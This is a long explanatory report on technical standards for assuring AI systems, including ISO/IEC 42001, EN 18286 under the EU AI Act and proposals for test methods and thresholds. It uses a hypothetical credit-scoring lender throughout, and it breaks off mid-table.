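# Technical standards for assuring AI systems across their lifecycle

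## What assurance, testing and standards each do

AI assurance means evaluating an AI system, and the processes behind it, against stated criteria so that others can justifiably rely on the evaluation. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and people in cyber security and quality management use it too. Those who might want to rely on an evaluation include firms that buy AI systems, regulators, and members of the public whose loans or benefits depend on a system's output, and few of them can inspect the system themselves.

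Technical standards are the usual way to make evaluations comparable. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, which a committee of experts writes down so that buyers and suppliers who have never met can expect the same thing. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) claims that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

AI standards so far mostly cover what an organisation must achieve or which processes it must run. They seldom specify which tests would show that a particular system is resilient or free from unwanted bias, or how to keep the evidence valid once the system changes. People disagree about whether standards should or could specify these things.

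### A lender's claim

In a hypothetical case, a consumer lender buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor. The model scores applicants from the data on their application forms, and the lender approves those who score above a cut-off. The lender adjusts the model on its own records of past loans before using it, then updates it twice a year. It tells the investors who fund its loans that the model is "fair and resilient". What would the lender have to show before the investors could rely on that claim?

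A lender that claims its model is "fair" and "resilient" would first have to specify which version it means. The vendor may have tested its product thoroughly, but the lender has changed it since and will change it again in six months. The lender would also have to define both words. "Fair" could mean that a man and a woman with the same finances get the same decision, or that the lender approves men and women at similar rates, and a model can meet one definition without meeting the other. "Resilient" could refer to corrupted data, applicants who game the form, or a recession. Nobody can check the claim until the lender replaces these words with criteria, the benchmarks an auditor uses to judge it. For a model, a criterion usually needs a metric, a test method and a tolerance. For example, the lender could specify that approval rates for men and women, measured on last quarter's applications,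 must differ by no more than a stated number of percentage points.

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses five features to recognise an assurance engagement. The engagement needs three parties, here the lender, the investors and a practitioner. It also needs an appropriate subject matter, such as the model's decisions over a given period, and suitable criteria for judging it. The practitioner gathers evidence on how well the subject matter meets the criteria and gives a conclusion in a written report. So far the lender has only a loosely described subject matter and investors it would like to convince.

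### Testing the model, checking the controls, giving an opinion

Testing the model means running it and recording its outputs. ICAEW gives the example of checking a credit model for gender bias by resubmitting an application with only the applicant's gender changed, to see whether the decision changes too. The lender could do this with a thousand past applications. Each changed decision would be direct evidence that the gender field affected the outcome.

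The test is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but it checks only the gender field itself. If the lender deleted that field before training, there is nothing to flip, so the model passes automatically, even if other fields, such as a first name or a record of a changed surname, carry much of the same information.

Checking controls means examining the policies and procedures that an organisation uses to reduce risk. In ICAEW's matching example, the examiner reviews the documentation of how gender, and proxies for it, were removed from the training data. The examiner decides from these records, without running the model, whether the lender has a sensible procedure and followed it. The lender would have other controls worth examining, such as a sign-off before each half-yearly update and a rule about who may change the cut-off.

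Neither activity produces an opinion. A firm could run the gender swap and report only that twelve decisions in a thousand flipped. Accountants call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out steps fixed in advance and reports the facts without a conclusion. To give an independent opinion, someone outside the lender has to weigh all the evidence against the criteria, then state whether the model meets them and how certain that conclusion is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that practitioners in other industries offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Even if no one lies to them, investors who mistake a list of findings for an opinion end up with what ICAEW calls false assurance, which is confidence that nothing justifies.

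Financial auditors have long distinguished direct tests from control checks, and their definitions carry over well to AI assurance. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022), from the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, defines a substantive procedure as one designed to detect material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. A test of controls evaluates how effectively the company's own controls prevent such errors, or detect and correct them. ACCA, an accountancy body, gives the example of a purchasing control in which the company raises an order for every purchase and a suitably senior person authorises it. An auditor would test that control by checking a sample of orders for authorisation, and would test the purchases themselves by taking entries from the ledger and looking for evidence that the goods arrived.

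For AI, a substantive test directly checks whether the system behaves as claimed. A test of controls checks that the procedures meant to keep the system sound exist and work.

The FRC also regulates how auditors combine tests of controls with substantive procedures. Auditors must test controls if they plan to rely on them, or if substantive procedures alone cannot supply enough evidence. But finding no errors through substantive procedures is not evidence that the controls are effective. In the lender's case, passing the gender-swap test in March does not show that the update procedure will keep the model passing in September. The most important rule for AI is that auditors must carry out substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever their assessment of the risk. Good controls can therefore reduce the amount of direct testing but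 cannot replace it.

ICAEW favours the opposite emphasis for machine learning. It argues that tests of detail alone may be unable to establish whether a learned system works correctly, and that in those cases the practitioner should concentrate on tests of control. The two positions are compatible, because concentrating on controls does not rule out testing the model as well, and the FRC's rule governs financial statements, not AI models. But they prioritise different kinds of test, and much of the argument over AI standards is about which kind to emphasise.

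### Two words without settled meanings

ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told accountants at a conference that AI assurance has no fixed definition. The term "audit" doesn't have one either.

Researchers define "audit" differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define audits as somewhat punitive examinations of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for work that covers both processes and outcomes, runs throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal on how to report evaluations of AI models, uses "audit" in a third way, for any systematic evaluation by an organisation, inside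 or outside the developer, before or after release.

For the accountancy body ICAEW, the statutory audit of a company's accounts is one of several kinds of assurance engagement, while many other activities are called audits with little or no regulation. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, defines AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. Under that definition, the lender could carry out assurance entirely by itself, without involving an outsider or producing an opinion. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, compiled MITRE's glossary from roughly 50 frameworks and reports and found many clashing or missing definitions.

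If the lender announces that its model "passed an audit", an investor learns little. The lender's own staff may have run a benchmark, or a consultant may have read the procedures without testing the model.

From here on, "audit" means a systematic, independent examination of evidence to decide how far a system or organisation meets stated criteria. An audit can take place at any time and cover outcomes, processes or both. This definition closely follows the one in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO also classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation audits it, as when the lender examines its vendor. Certifiers and regulators conduct third-party audits. AI assurance is the broader term and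 includes testing, auditing and reporting the result.

### The stages of a system's life

The lender's claim also needs a date. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), divides the life of an AI system into eight stages. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

| Stage | What happens in the lender's case |
|---|---|
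| Inception | The vendor decides to build a scoring model; the lender decides to buy one, and for which loans |
| Design and development | The vendor trains the model; the lender adjusts it on its own loan records |
| Verification and validation | The lender tests the adjusted model before use |
| Deployment | The lender connects the model to its application system |
| Operation and monitoring | The model scores real applicants; staff track approvals, defaults and complaints |
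| Continuous validation | Staff keep checking on fresh data that scores still predict repayment |
| Re-evaluation | The lender reconsiders whether the model still suits its purpose |
| Retirement | The lender switches the model off and keeps the records it may need to answer complaints |

Other bodies divide the lifecycle differently. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has three stages (discover, operate and retire), with training and evaluation in the first.

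The lender goes through the lifecycle stages repeatedly, because every half-yearly update sends the model back to development. Tests from the previous round were run on the old version of the model. Even between updates, the applicants may change while the model stays the same. This is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that can make earlier test results invalid. ICAEW raises a similar problem with systems that retrain continually on live data, and suggests a programme of occasional reviews instead of one-off assurance. Safety engineers sometimes maintain an assurance case, a structured argument linking a claim to its evidence, which they revise when the system changes.

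Much of the early work also took place at the vendor. The lender can test the model it received, but neither the lender nor an auditor it hires can test the vendor's controls over training data unless the vendor opens its records.

### Kinds of standard, and who writes them

Four kinds of standard could help the lender, each with a different part of the problem.

A terminology standard defines shared terms. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which treats robustness, reliability and resilience as separate topics. The lender and its auditor can use it to agree on what "resilient" means, but not to tell whether the model is resilient.

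A management-system standard covers how an organisation governs its work, whatever its products do. The leading one is ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2023). It applies to organisations of any size or type. Tim McGarr of BSI, the British Standards Institution, described it at the 2025 conference as the most widely used AI standard. The lender could obtain a certificate against it, which would cover how the lender manages AI. The credit model would be covered only as one of the things the lender manages.

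Test-method standards come closest to what the investors want. One published example is ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression models, which the UK government lists under measurement and test methods. ISO/IEC 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, is broader and had reached the publication stage in August 2025. It describes testing techniques for AI systems, explains how metrics can fit into them, and maps test processes to the verification and validation stage. Its stated scope does not include an acceptance threshold, the measured value at which a system passes or fails. The same gap appears in the UK government's guide to the standards relevant to a bias audit, which lists the same two ISO/IEC documents for how much bias is acceptable as it does for how to measure bias.

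Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection, certification or self-assessment, that something meets specified requirements. Some standards apply to the assessors themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), for example, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors, such as the UK Accreditation Service, check that certifiers like BSI do their job properly. If the lender seeks certification, the certifier checks its management system, but neither the certifier nor the accreditor necessarily tests the model on loan applications.

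A single committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, developed all these examples. ISO and IEC set it up in 2017 as the AI subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the UK, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its liaison organisations include the European Commission and Consumers International. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on standards.

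Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which has 18 published standards and 35 in development. JTC 21 writes standards mainly to support EU law. An organisation that follows certain European standards can gain a presumption of conformity, meaning it is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. JTC 21 has published EN 18286, on quality management for the EU AI Act, but its standard on managing bias was still a draft in July. National bodies contribute to both committees, including those from small countries. Luxembourg's AI committee, for example, has 28 delegates with access to the European and international work.

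The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes standards outside this structure but is in liaison with SC 42. The UK government lists IEEE's P7003, on algorithmic bias, among the documents that help an auditor define "bias" and "fairness". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contributes guidance, notably its AI Risk Management Framework. Kim and colleagues group the framework with ISO/IEC 42001 as material that organisations mainly use internally to govern their systems, and they doubt that internal processes can earn as much trust as an outside examination.

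### Four views and four questions

People who want more from assurance, testing and standards disagree about what is missing. Some think standards should set the outcomes an organisation must achieve and the processes it must run, and leave the choice of tests to those who know the system. Others want standards to name the test method and the threshold, so that two auditors who examine the same model reach the same verdict. Some in the audit profession hold that existing rules such as ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts, already cover how to gather evidence and form an opinion. A fourth view, set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is that auditors should examine both the most capable general-purpose models and the safety and security practices of the companies that build them.

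Four questions divide them:

- Can a standard turn "free from unwanted bias" into a test that different auditors can repeat with the same result?
- Can it do so for "resilient", when nobody knows in advance which faults, attacks and changes a system will meet?
- What do tests leave unassured over a system's life, as the system, its data and its users change?
- Does a certificate for an organisation's processes predict how its AI systems behave?

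## The case for standards that set outcomes and processes

People who argue that standards should set outcomes and processes, and leave the tests to firms, are largely defending AI standards as they are. EU product law already works this way, and the first AI standard produced under it is EN 18286, which covers quality management.

### Outcomes and processes are different things

An outcome-based requirement describes a result, such as a credit model giving the same decision to a man and a woman with the same finances. A process-based requirement describes the work a vendor must do, such as keeping and following a written procedure for finding gender effects and recording what it did about any it found. People often confuse the two because neither specifies a test method. A vendor could follow its procedure and still sell a biased model, or sell a fair one by luck with no procedure. An auditor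 would therefore need a substantive test to check the result and a test of controls to check the work.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework shows how easily outcomes and processes can be confused. NIST describes the core of the framework as a set of outcomes and actions. One of the outcomes is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. In this report's terms, that is a process, because a firm could achieve it by evaluating a badly biased model and documenting the results.

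Laws typically state outcomes. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public-comment draft of EN 18286, defines an "essential requirement" as a legal statement of the results a product must attain, or the hazards its maker must deal with, "without specifying the technical solutions". For example, Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A management standard then prescribes processes for achieving these outcomes.

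Parts of the same Act also regulate process. Article 17 requires a quality management system, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases. And "an appropriate level" is not an outcome anyone could test until somebody decides what level is appropriate for credit scoring. Under EN 18286, the provider mostly decides this.

### Why keep the text general?

The best argument for general standards is that tolerable error depends on use. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses, and the AI Act also lists credit scoring. Suppose a standard for all of them capped errors at 5 percent. A credit model that wrongly turns down 500 of 10,000 good applicants makes them spend time applying elsewhere, perhaps at a higher interest rate. A fall detector for elderly people that misses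 500 of 10,000 falls leaves 500 people on the floor. A cap strict enough for the fall detector would probably keep every credit model off the market, because nobody can predict repayment that well.

One reply is that standards could set different numbers for different uses. This is reasonable, but it would require many more documents from committees that are already late with the general ones.

The second argument also concerns delay, because methods change faster than committees can write standards. The European Commission asked for AI Act standards in May 2023, and the first one gained legal effect in October 2026. A committee that had fixed a list of attacks or benchmarks at the start would have ended up with a list chosen for older systems. A requirement to "define a test plan that fits the intended purpose" doesn't become outdated in the same way.

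This argument is weaker than it looks. Generality keeps a text from going out of date but doesn't make it quick to write, since EN 18286 contains hardly any test methods and still took more than three years. Some measurements, such as the difference between the approval rates for men and women, are also stable enough that they won't be obsolete by the next revision.

Firms also value the freedom to choose how they comply. CEN-CENELEC's draft gives the example of a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that uses a technical solution it developed itself, based on a detailed risk assessment of that use. A standard that required one method could shut out a better one, or favour firms that already used the required method. Every developer would also know exactly which test to train for.

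If a standard leaves out a threshold, the company selling the system sets it, not a parliament. This weakens the objection that standards committees shouldn't set thresholds because they are unelected and a choice such as how large a gap between men and women a lender may tolerate is partly a question about rights. The committees' work already attracts criticism on this score. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that in November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed. Who sits on the committees would matter less if they decided less, but the companies that would decide instead are also unelected.

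General standards have support outside industry. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes how ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. The announcement presents the standard as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. Such processes give consumer groups something more definite to check than a legal term such as "appropriate".

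These arguments make a strong case against a universal threshold but a weaker one against a standard method of measurement. A committee could specify which groups to compare, over what period and with how many applications, and let someone else decide how large a gap is tolerable.

### From law to presumption of conformity

Most duties in the AI Act fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the running example, the vendor is the provider. The lender could count as one too, because it alters the model before using it.

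A standard acquires legal force in six steps:

1. **Legislators write the essential requirements.** For high-risk AI these concern risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and the trio of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. **The Commission requests standards.** It sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and revised it in June 2025.
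3. **A committee drafts them.** For AI that is JTC 21, whose secretariat Danish Standards runs.
4. **National bodies comment and vote.** CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft of EN 18286 for public enquiry in October 2025. Their members come from 34 countries, some of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.
5. **The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal,** where the EU publishes its laws. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the start of EN 18286's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.
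6. **Providers who follow the cited standard gain a presumption of conformity.**

A European standard gives providers no legal advantage until the fifth step. After that, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Following the standard remains voluntary. For credit scoring, the AI Act also lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the presumption may matter most in documentation that no outsider reads unless something goes wrong.

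The presumption reaches only as far as the standard does. The European Commission's revised request describes it as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, to the extent that a cited standard covers them. EN 18286 covers very little of that range. A table at the back of CEN-CENELEC's draft matches its clauses to three articles of the Act:

- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation;
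- Article 17, on the quality management system, except for its second paragraph;
- Article 72, on monitoring a system once it is on the market.

The table omits Article 10 on data and Article 15 on accuracy and robustness. A provider that follows EN 18286 would therefore be presumed to comply on quality management, but not on the accuracy of its model or the soundness of its training data. Even the draft's coverage of risk management is conditional on the provider also using a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

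That table dates from October 2025. The scope of the presumption today depends on the annex in the published standard and on any restriction in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and either could differ from the draft. The decision's wording matters a good deal because Article 17 lies outside the range in the Commission's request.

### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

The clauses that follow also come from the enquiry draft. Its cover has a warning that the text may change without notice, and at least the scope did change. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the approved text, the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. The draft's scope included neither point, but it did include the word "improvement" in reference to the quality management system,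 which the later scope does not.

#### Choosing how to comply

For each essential requirement, the provider may rely on harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, "common specifications" that the Commission has adopted, other standards, its own technical solution, or a combination of these. Using other standards or its own solution requires more paperwork, because the provider must then list the requirements that harmonised standards and common specifications don't fully cover, justify the measures it chose, and supply objective evidence that it meets each one.

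The provider then translates the law into requirements for its own system. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires these to be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other, and possible to verify or validate. The credit vendor might turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a rule that the model, when comparing an applicant who later repaid with one who later defaulted, must score the repayer higher at least 75 percent of the time. The draft requires the vendor to have some rule of this kind but does not specify whether 75 percent is enough.

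#### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, while validation checks whether those specifications are adequate for its intended purpose. For verification, the provider must document test plans that suit the intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. The plans must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. They must also follow best practice and set out the test conditions so that the tests can be reproduced.

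The provider validates the system during and after development, and decides how often. It must complete validation before the system goes on the market, and must also validate smaller modifications before releasing them. It must produce written evidence of the results and conclusions for both activities.

This clause is more demanding than critics of process standards sometimes suggest. A vendor needs a method, some sort of pass mark and a record, not just a statement that it "tested for fairness".

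But the vendor chooses the limit for passing. Suppose two vendors test their credit models and both find that the model approves 62 percent of men and 57 percent of women, a gap of five percentage points. The first vendor had set a limit of two points, so its model fails, while the second had set a limit of ten, so its model passes. Both have a documented method with a numerical limit, and an outsider could reproduce either test. A buyer who compared the two verdicts would conclude that the second model was fairer, even though the measured gap is identical.

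The second vendor would still have to justify its limit as appropriate to the intended purpose and, through its risk management system, judge the remaining risk acceptable. The vendor makes both judgements itself, at least until a regulator asks about them.

#### Data management

The draft requires a provider to have systems and procedures for acquiring, collecting, analysing, labelling, storing, filtering, mining, aggregating and retaining data, and for anything else it does to the data before release. The provider must also document how it sets data requirements, plans and prepares data, and disposes of data when it retires the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

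For the credit vendor, that means having a labelling procedure that defines, for example, how many missed payments count as a default. The clause doesn't set the number of missed payments, a minimum quantity of data, or a measure of how well past borrowers represent future applicants. CEN-CENELEC's draft refers to two other drafts for that detail, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias.

#### Changes

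Providers must run a change management process that covers both planned and unintended changes. They must review the system repeatedly so that they notice when its risks change, and update the documentation for every version.

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

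The draft lets providers plan around this by describing "pre-determined changes" in advance. The description covers the data, test methods and acceptance limits they will use, the update procedure, and an assessment of the combined effect of all the planned changes. The credit vendor could describe its half-yearly retraining this way, stating which loan records go in, which tests the new version must pass and what performance it expects. It could then release each version that passes without reopening the whole assessment. This is a sensible answer to a practical problem, but it also lets a vendor with loose limits approve its own updates against those limits for years.

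#### Monitoring after release

Post-market monitoring runs from the day a system goes on the market until nobody uses it. It must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies, track whether risk controls work, and draw on feedback from people inside and outside the company, including those the system affects. The draft calls for monitoring that is "active and systematic", so waiting for complaints would not be enough.

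The credit vendor can't easily monitor its system because the lender holds the data on who was approved and who defaulted. If a provider can't monitor its system directly and needs the user to do so to reduce risk, the draft requires the provider to put monitoring requirements for the user in the instructions for use. The provider must then consider including technical requirements, recommended tools and the skills the user's staff should have.

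Procedures for handling failures must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of the provider's quality objectives. The draft mentions single events, a build-up of events over a period, changes in performance over time, and tolerances. The provider again sets the values, so it could, for example, check approval rates weekly or once a year.

The only fixed numbers are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which come from the AI Act itself. Providers must report an incident within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone died, and fifteen days in other cases.

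#### Who checks the provider's choices?

Defenders of this design reasonably argue that even when providers set their own pass marks, others can hold them to those limits because they are written down before the test. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, a competent authority can obtain the documentation needed to demonstrate compliance by making a reasoned request. If the authority thinks a limit of ten percentage points is indefensible for consumer credit, it can challenge the provider. Over time, such challenges could produce better-informed thresholds than a committee would have guessed.

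That answer depends on regulators having the staff and expertise to read the files. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges that member states were late in setting up their supervisory arrangements and conformity assessment frameworks. For now, the general standard has arrived before some of the people who are supposed to enforce it, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that "This standard changes everything" seems premature.

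### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two older documents take a similar approach without the legal framework. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set objectives for its use of AI, assess risks and the system's impact on people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and system monitoring. The organisation decides which it needs and justifies leaving any out. Under one control, it defines verification and validation measures for its systems and specifies criteria for using them. As in EN 18286, the organisation sets the values.

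The two standards define success differently. An organisation certified against ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI in line with its own policy and objectives and the legal duties that apply to it. In CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18286, "quality" means meeting regulatory requirements, not customers' expectations. The draft adapts several passages from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on policy and top management, but adds a strategy for regulatory compliance and a clause on operation, which includes changes and post-market monitoring. A comparison table in the draft lists no matching main clause in ISO/IEC 42001 for either, although that standard's annex has controls on some of the same subjects. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give the credit vendor a head start on EN 18286, but not a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

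NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is looser still. It is voluntary guidance that sorts the work into four functions:

- govern, which covers policies and responsibilities;
- map, which covers the system's context and who it could harm;
- measure, which covers testing and tracking;
- manage, which covers acting on the results.

Under "measure", organisations evaluate security, resilience and fairness, and document what they find. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. It would help a lender a lot in deciding which questions to ask, but would be of very little use to investors who want to know whether the lender's model passed, because it sets no pass criteria.

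### The timetable

The Commission's original deadline for the AI Act standards was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The EU responded by changing the law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The Council of the EU (2026) dates the European Parliament's position to 16 June and its own decision to 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May in the Parliament's timeline can't be right. In the preamble, the legislators gave the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than they expected.

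Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Without the postponement, the credit vendor's duties would have begun more than two months before the Commission cited the first standard.

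As of October 2026 EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the AI Act, and the rest were still in development. The main ones, with the articles that CEN-CENELEC expects them to support, are these:

| Draft | Subject | AI Act article |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10, through the dataset standard |
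| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

Further drafts cover event logging and ways to evaluate language and computer-vision systems. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October. It instead points developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not confer a presumption of conformity.

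The drafts also depend on each other. The dataset standard relies on the bias standard for the parts of Article 10 that deal with finding and correcting bias, so a delay to one affects both. If neither is ready by December 2027, the credit vendor can still sell its model, but it will have to choose its own method of testing for bias and justify it in its technical documentation, without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

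## The case for standards that specify test methods and thresholds

Until the standards on bias and datasets exist, every vendor, including the credit vendor, has to devise its own tests. People who want standards to specify test methods and thresholds see this as the main weakness of general standards. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that without standards each provider would have to "invent its own proof of adequacy", and assessors would struggle to compare providers' evidence. A standard that requires testing but lets providers choose the test has a milder form of the same problem.

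Suppose the lender asks three vendors how accurate their models are. The first says its model scores a borrower who repaid higher than one who defaulted 78 percent of the time. The second says 91 percent of its model's predictions were correct. The third says only 4 percent of the applicants its model would have approved defaulted.

All three figures could be true and well documented, and three auditors could each write a favourable report on one of them, but the lender still couldn't rank the models. If 8 percent of borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 92 percent of the time, which is better than the 91 percent claimed. The 4 percent depends on how many applicants the third vendor would have turned away.

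### What Carnegie and the JRC asked for in 2024

Much of this case dates from 2024, before any of the AI Act standards was finished. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), published that March by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued that immature standards would make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. A firm that doesn't know what a regulator will accept has to pay for advice and may test too much or too little. Pouget and Zuhdi thought the EU had already made this mistake with the GDPR, its data protection law, and that the law's lack of clarity hurt small and medium-sized firms most. Enforcement could be uneven because each member state's authorities may interpret a word like "appropriate" differently.

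Pouget and Zuhdi took their model of a good standard from medicine, where the Commission has written specifications for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These set the number of experiments, who administers the test (experts or laypeople), the metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance. Pouget and Zuhdi also described IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. It assigns each system one of four levels according to the risk if it fails, and uses a table to show what the developer must do at each level. Such a standard can demand more of dangerous products without applying one threshold to everything.

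The medical comparison is only partly fair to AI committees. A laboratory can check an HIV test by finding out whether the blood sample contains the virus, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

In October 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The paper calls for standards that address risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing international standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. It also calls for requirements on products as well as organisations. The text should be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", with criteria that both providers and assessors can apply, because a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity.

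But the JRC's researchers accepted that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk use, or to define fully how to measure them. They thought standards should mainly aim to make providers show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective. This is stricter than letting providers pick a threshold and document it, but two providers could still pick different thresholds.

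Some of these hopes have not been met. The JRC wanted the standards published well before August 2026, but by October only the one on quality management had legal effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later said the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems, but did not say whether the drafts had too little or too much. It also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard, partly because it uses the word "risk" differently from the AI Act, as the JRC's researchers had warned. Nobody can yet tell whether Pouget and Zuhdi were right about costs and enforcement, because the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring don't apply until December 2027.

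The Commission's criteria for accepting a standard support the use of specified tests. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 does not fit this last criterion well, because the article of the Act it supports is about how a company manages quality.

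### Shared methods, separate thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai agree with the previous section's main objection to thresholds, that tolerable error depends on use. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They therefore propose splitting the work between two layers of standards.

Horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, would set:

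- **Duties over the system's life.** The provider states the intended purpose, the operating conditions and foreseeable misuse. It then links each hazard to a control, and each control to a test.
- **Families of test methods.** One family would check performance on data unlike the training data, another would look at failures under stress, and a third would cover calibration, meaning whether borrowers with a predicted 10 percent risk of default do default about 10 percent of the time.
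- **The form of the evidence.** This covers what the documentation and logs must contain, an index, a table linking each piece of evidence to a legal provision, and a record of changes.
- **An assurance case.** The provider updates it after retraining, after changes to the data, or when operating conditions shift, and decides in advance which changes call for a new evaluation.

A sector profile would then add the metrics, operating conditions and acceptance thresholds for one field of use. The horizontal standard would contain "hooks", Bisconti and Galisai's term for the marked places where these values go. For example, a profile for hospital triage could take the general tests and set minimum rates for detecting sick patients and for clearing healthy ones, at stated levels of disease in the population. It could also require calibration to hold across specified demographic groups. A rail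 profile could use the same tests with different thresholds.

Sharing test methods across industries would save work, because laboratories could reuse their tools and skills and committees would not have to define calibration again for each industry. Results would also be easier to compare. A lender choosing between vendors, for example, would see the same measurements in the same format.

It also creates work, because providers would have to assemble evidence from both layers and authorities would need to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai warn that each authority may assume another is responsible for a particular control. In consumer credit, for example, the authority enforcing the AI Act might assume that the banking supervisor had checked how the vendor defines default, while the supervisor assumed that the AI Act authority had done so.

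Profile writers also have to make the hard decisions. Splitting the standard in two means that a fall detector's threshold doesn't apply to credit models, but they still have to choose a threshold for credit models.

### One requirement written three ways

The AI Act's accuracy requirement would read very differently under these approaches. Written as a legal outcome, it might be "The credit model achieves an appropriate level of accuracy."

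Written as a **process clause**, the requirement might read: "The provider shall choose an accuracy metric and an acceptance limit suited to the intended purpose, test the model against them before each release, and document the results and the reasons for its choices." In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

As a **test**, it needs at least five parts. The values below are hypothetical. The last column shows which layer would supply each part under Bisconti and Galisai's scheme.

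| Part | What the standard specifies | Layer |
|---|---|---|
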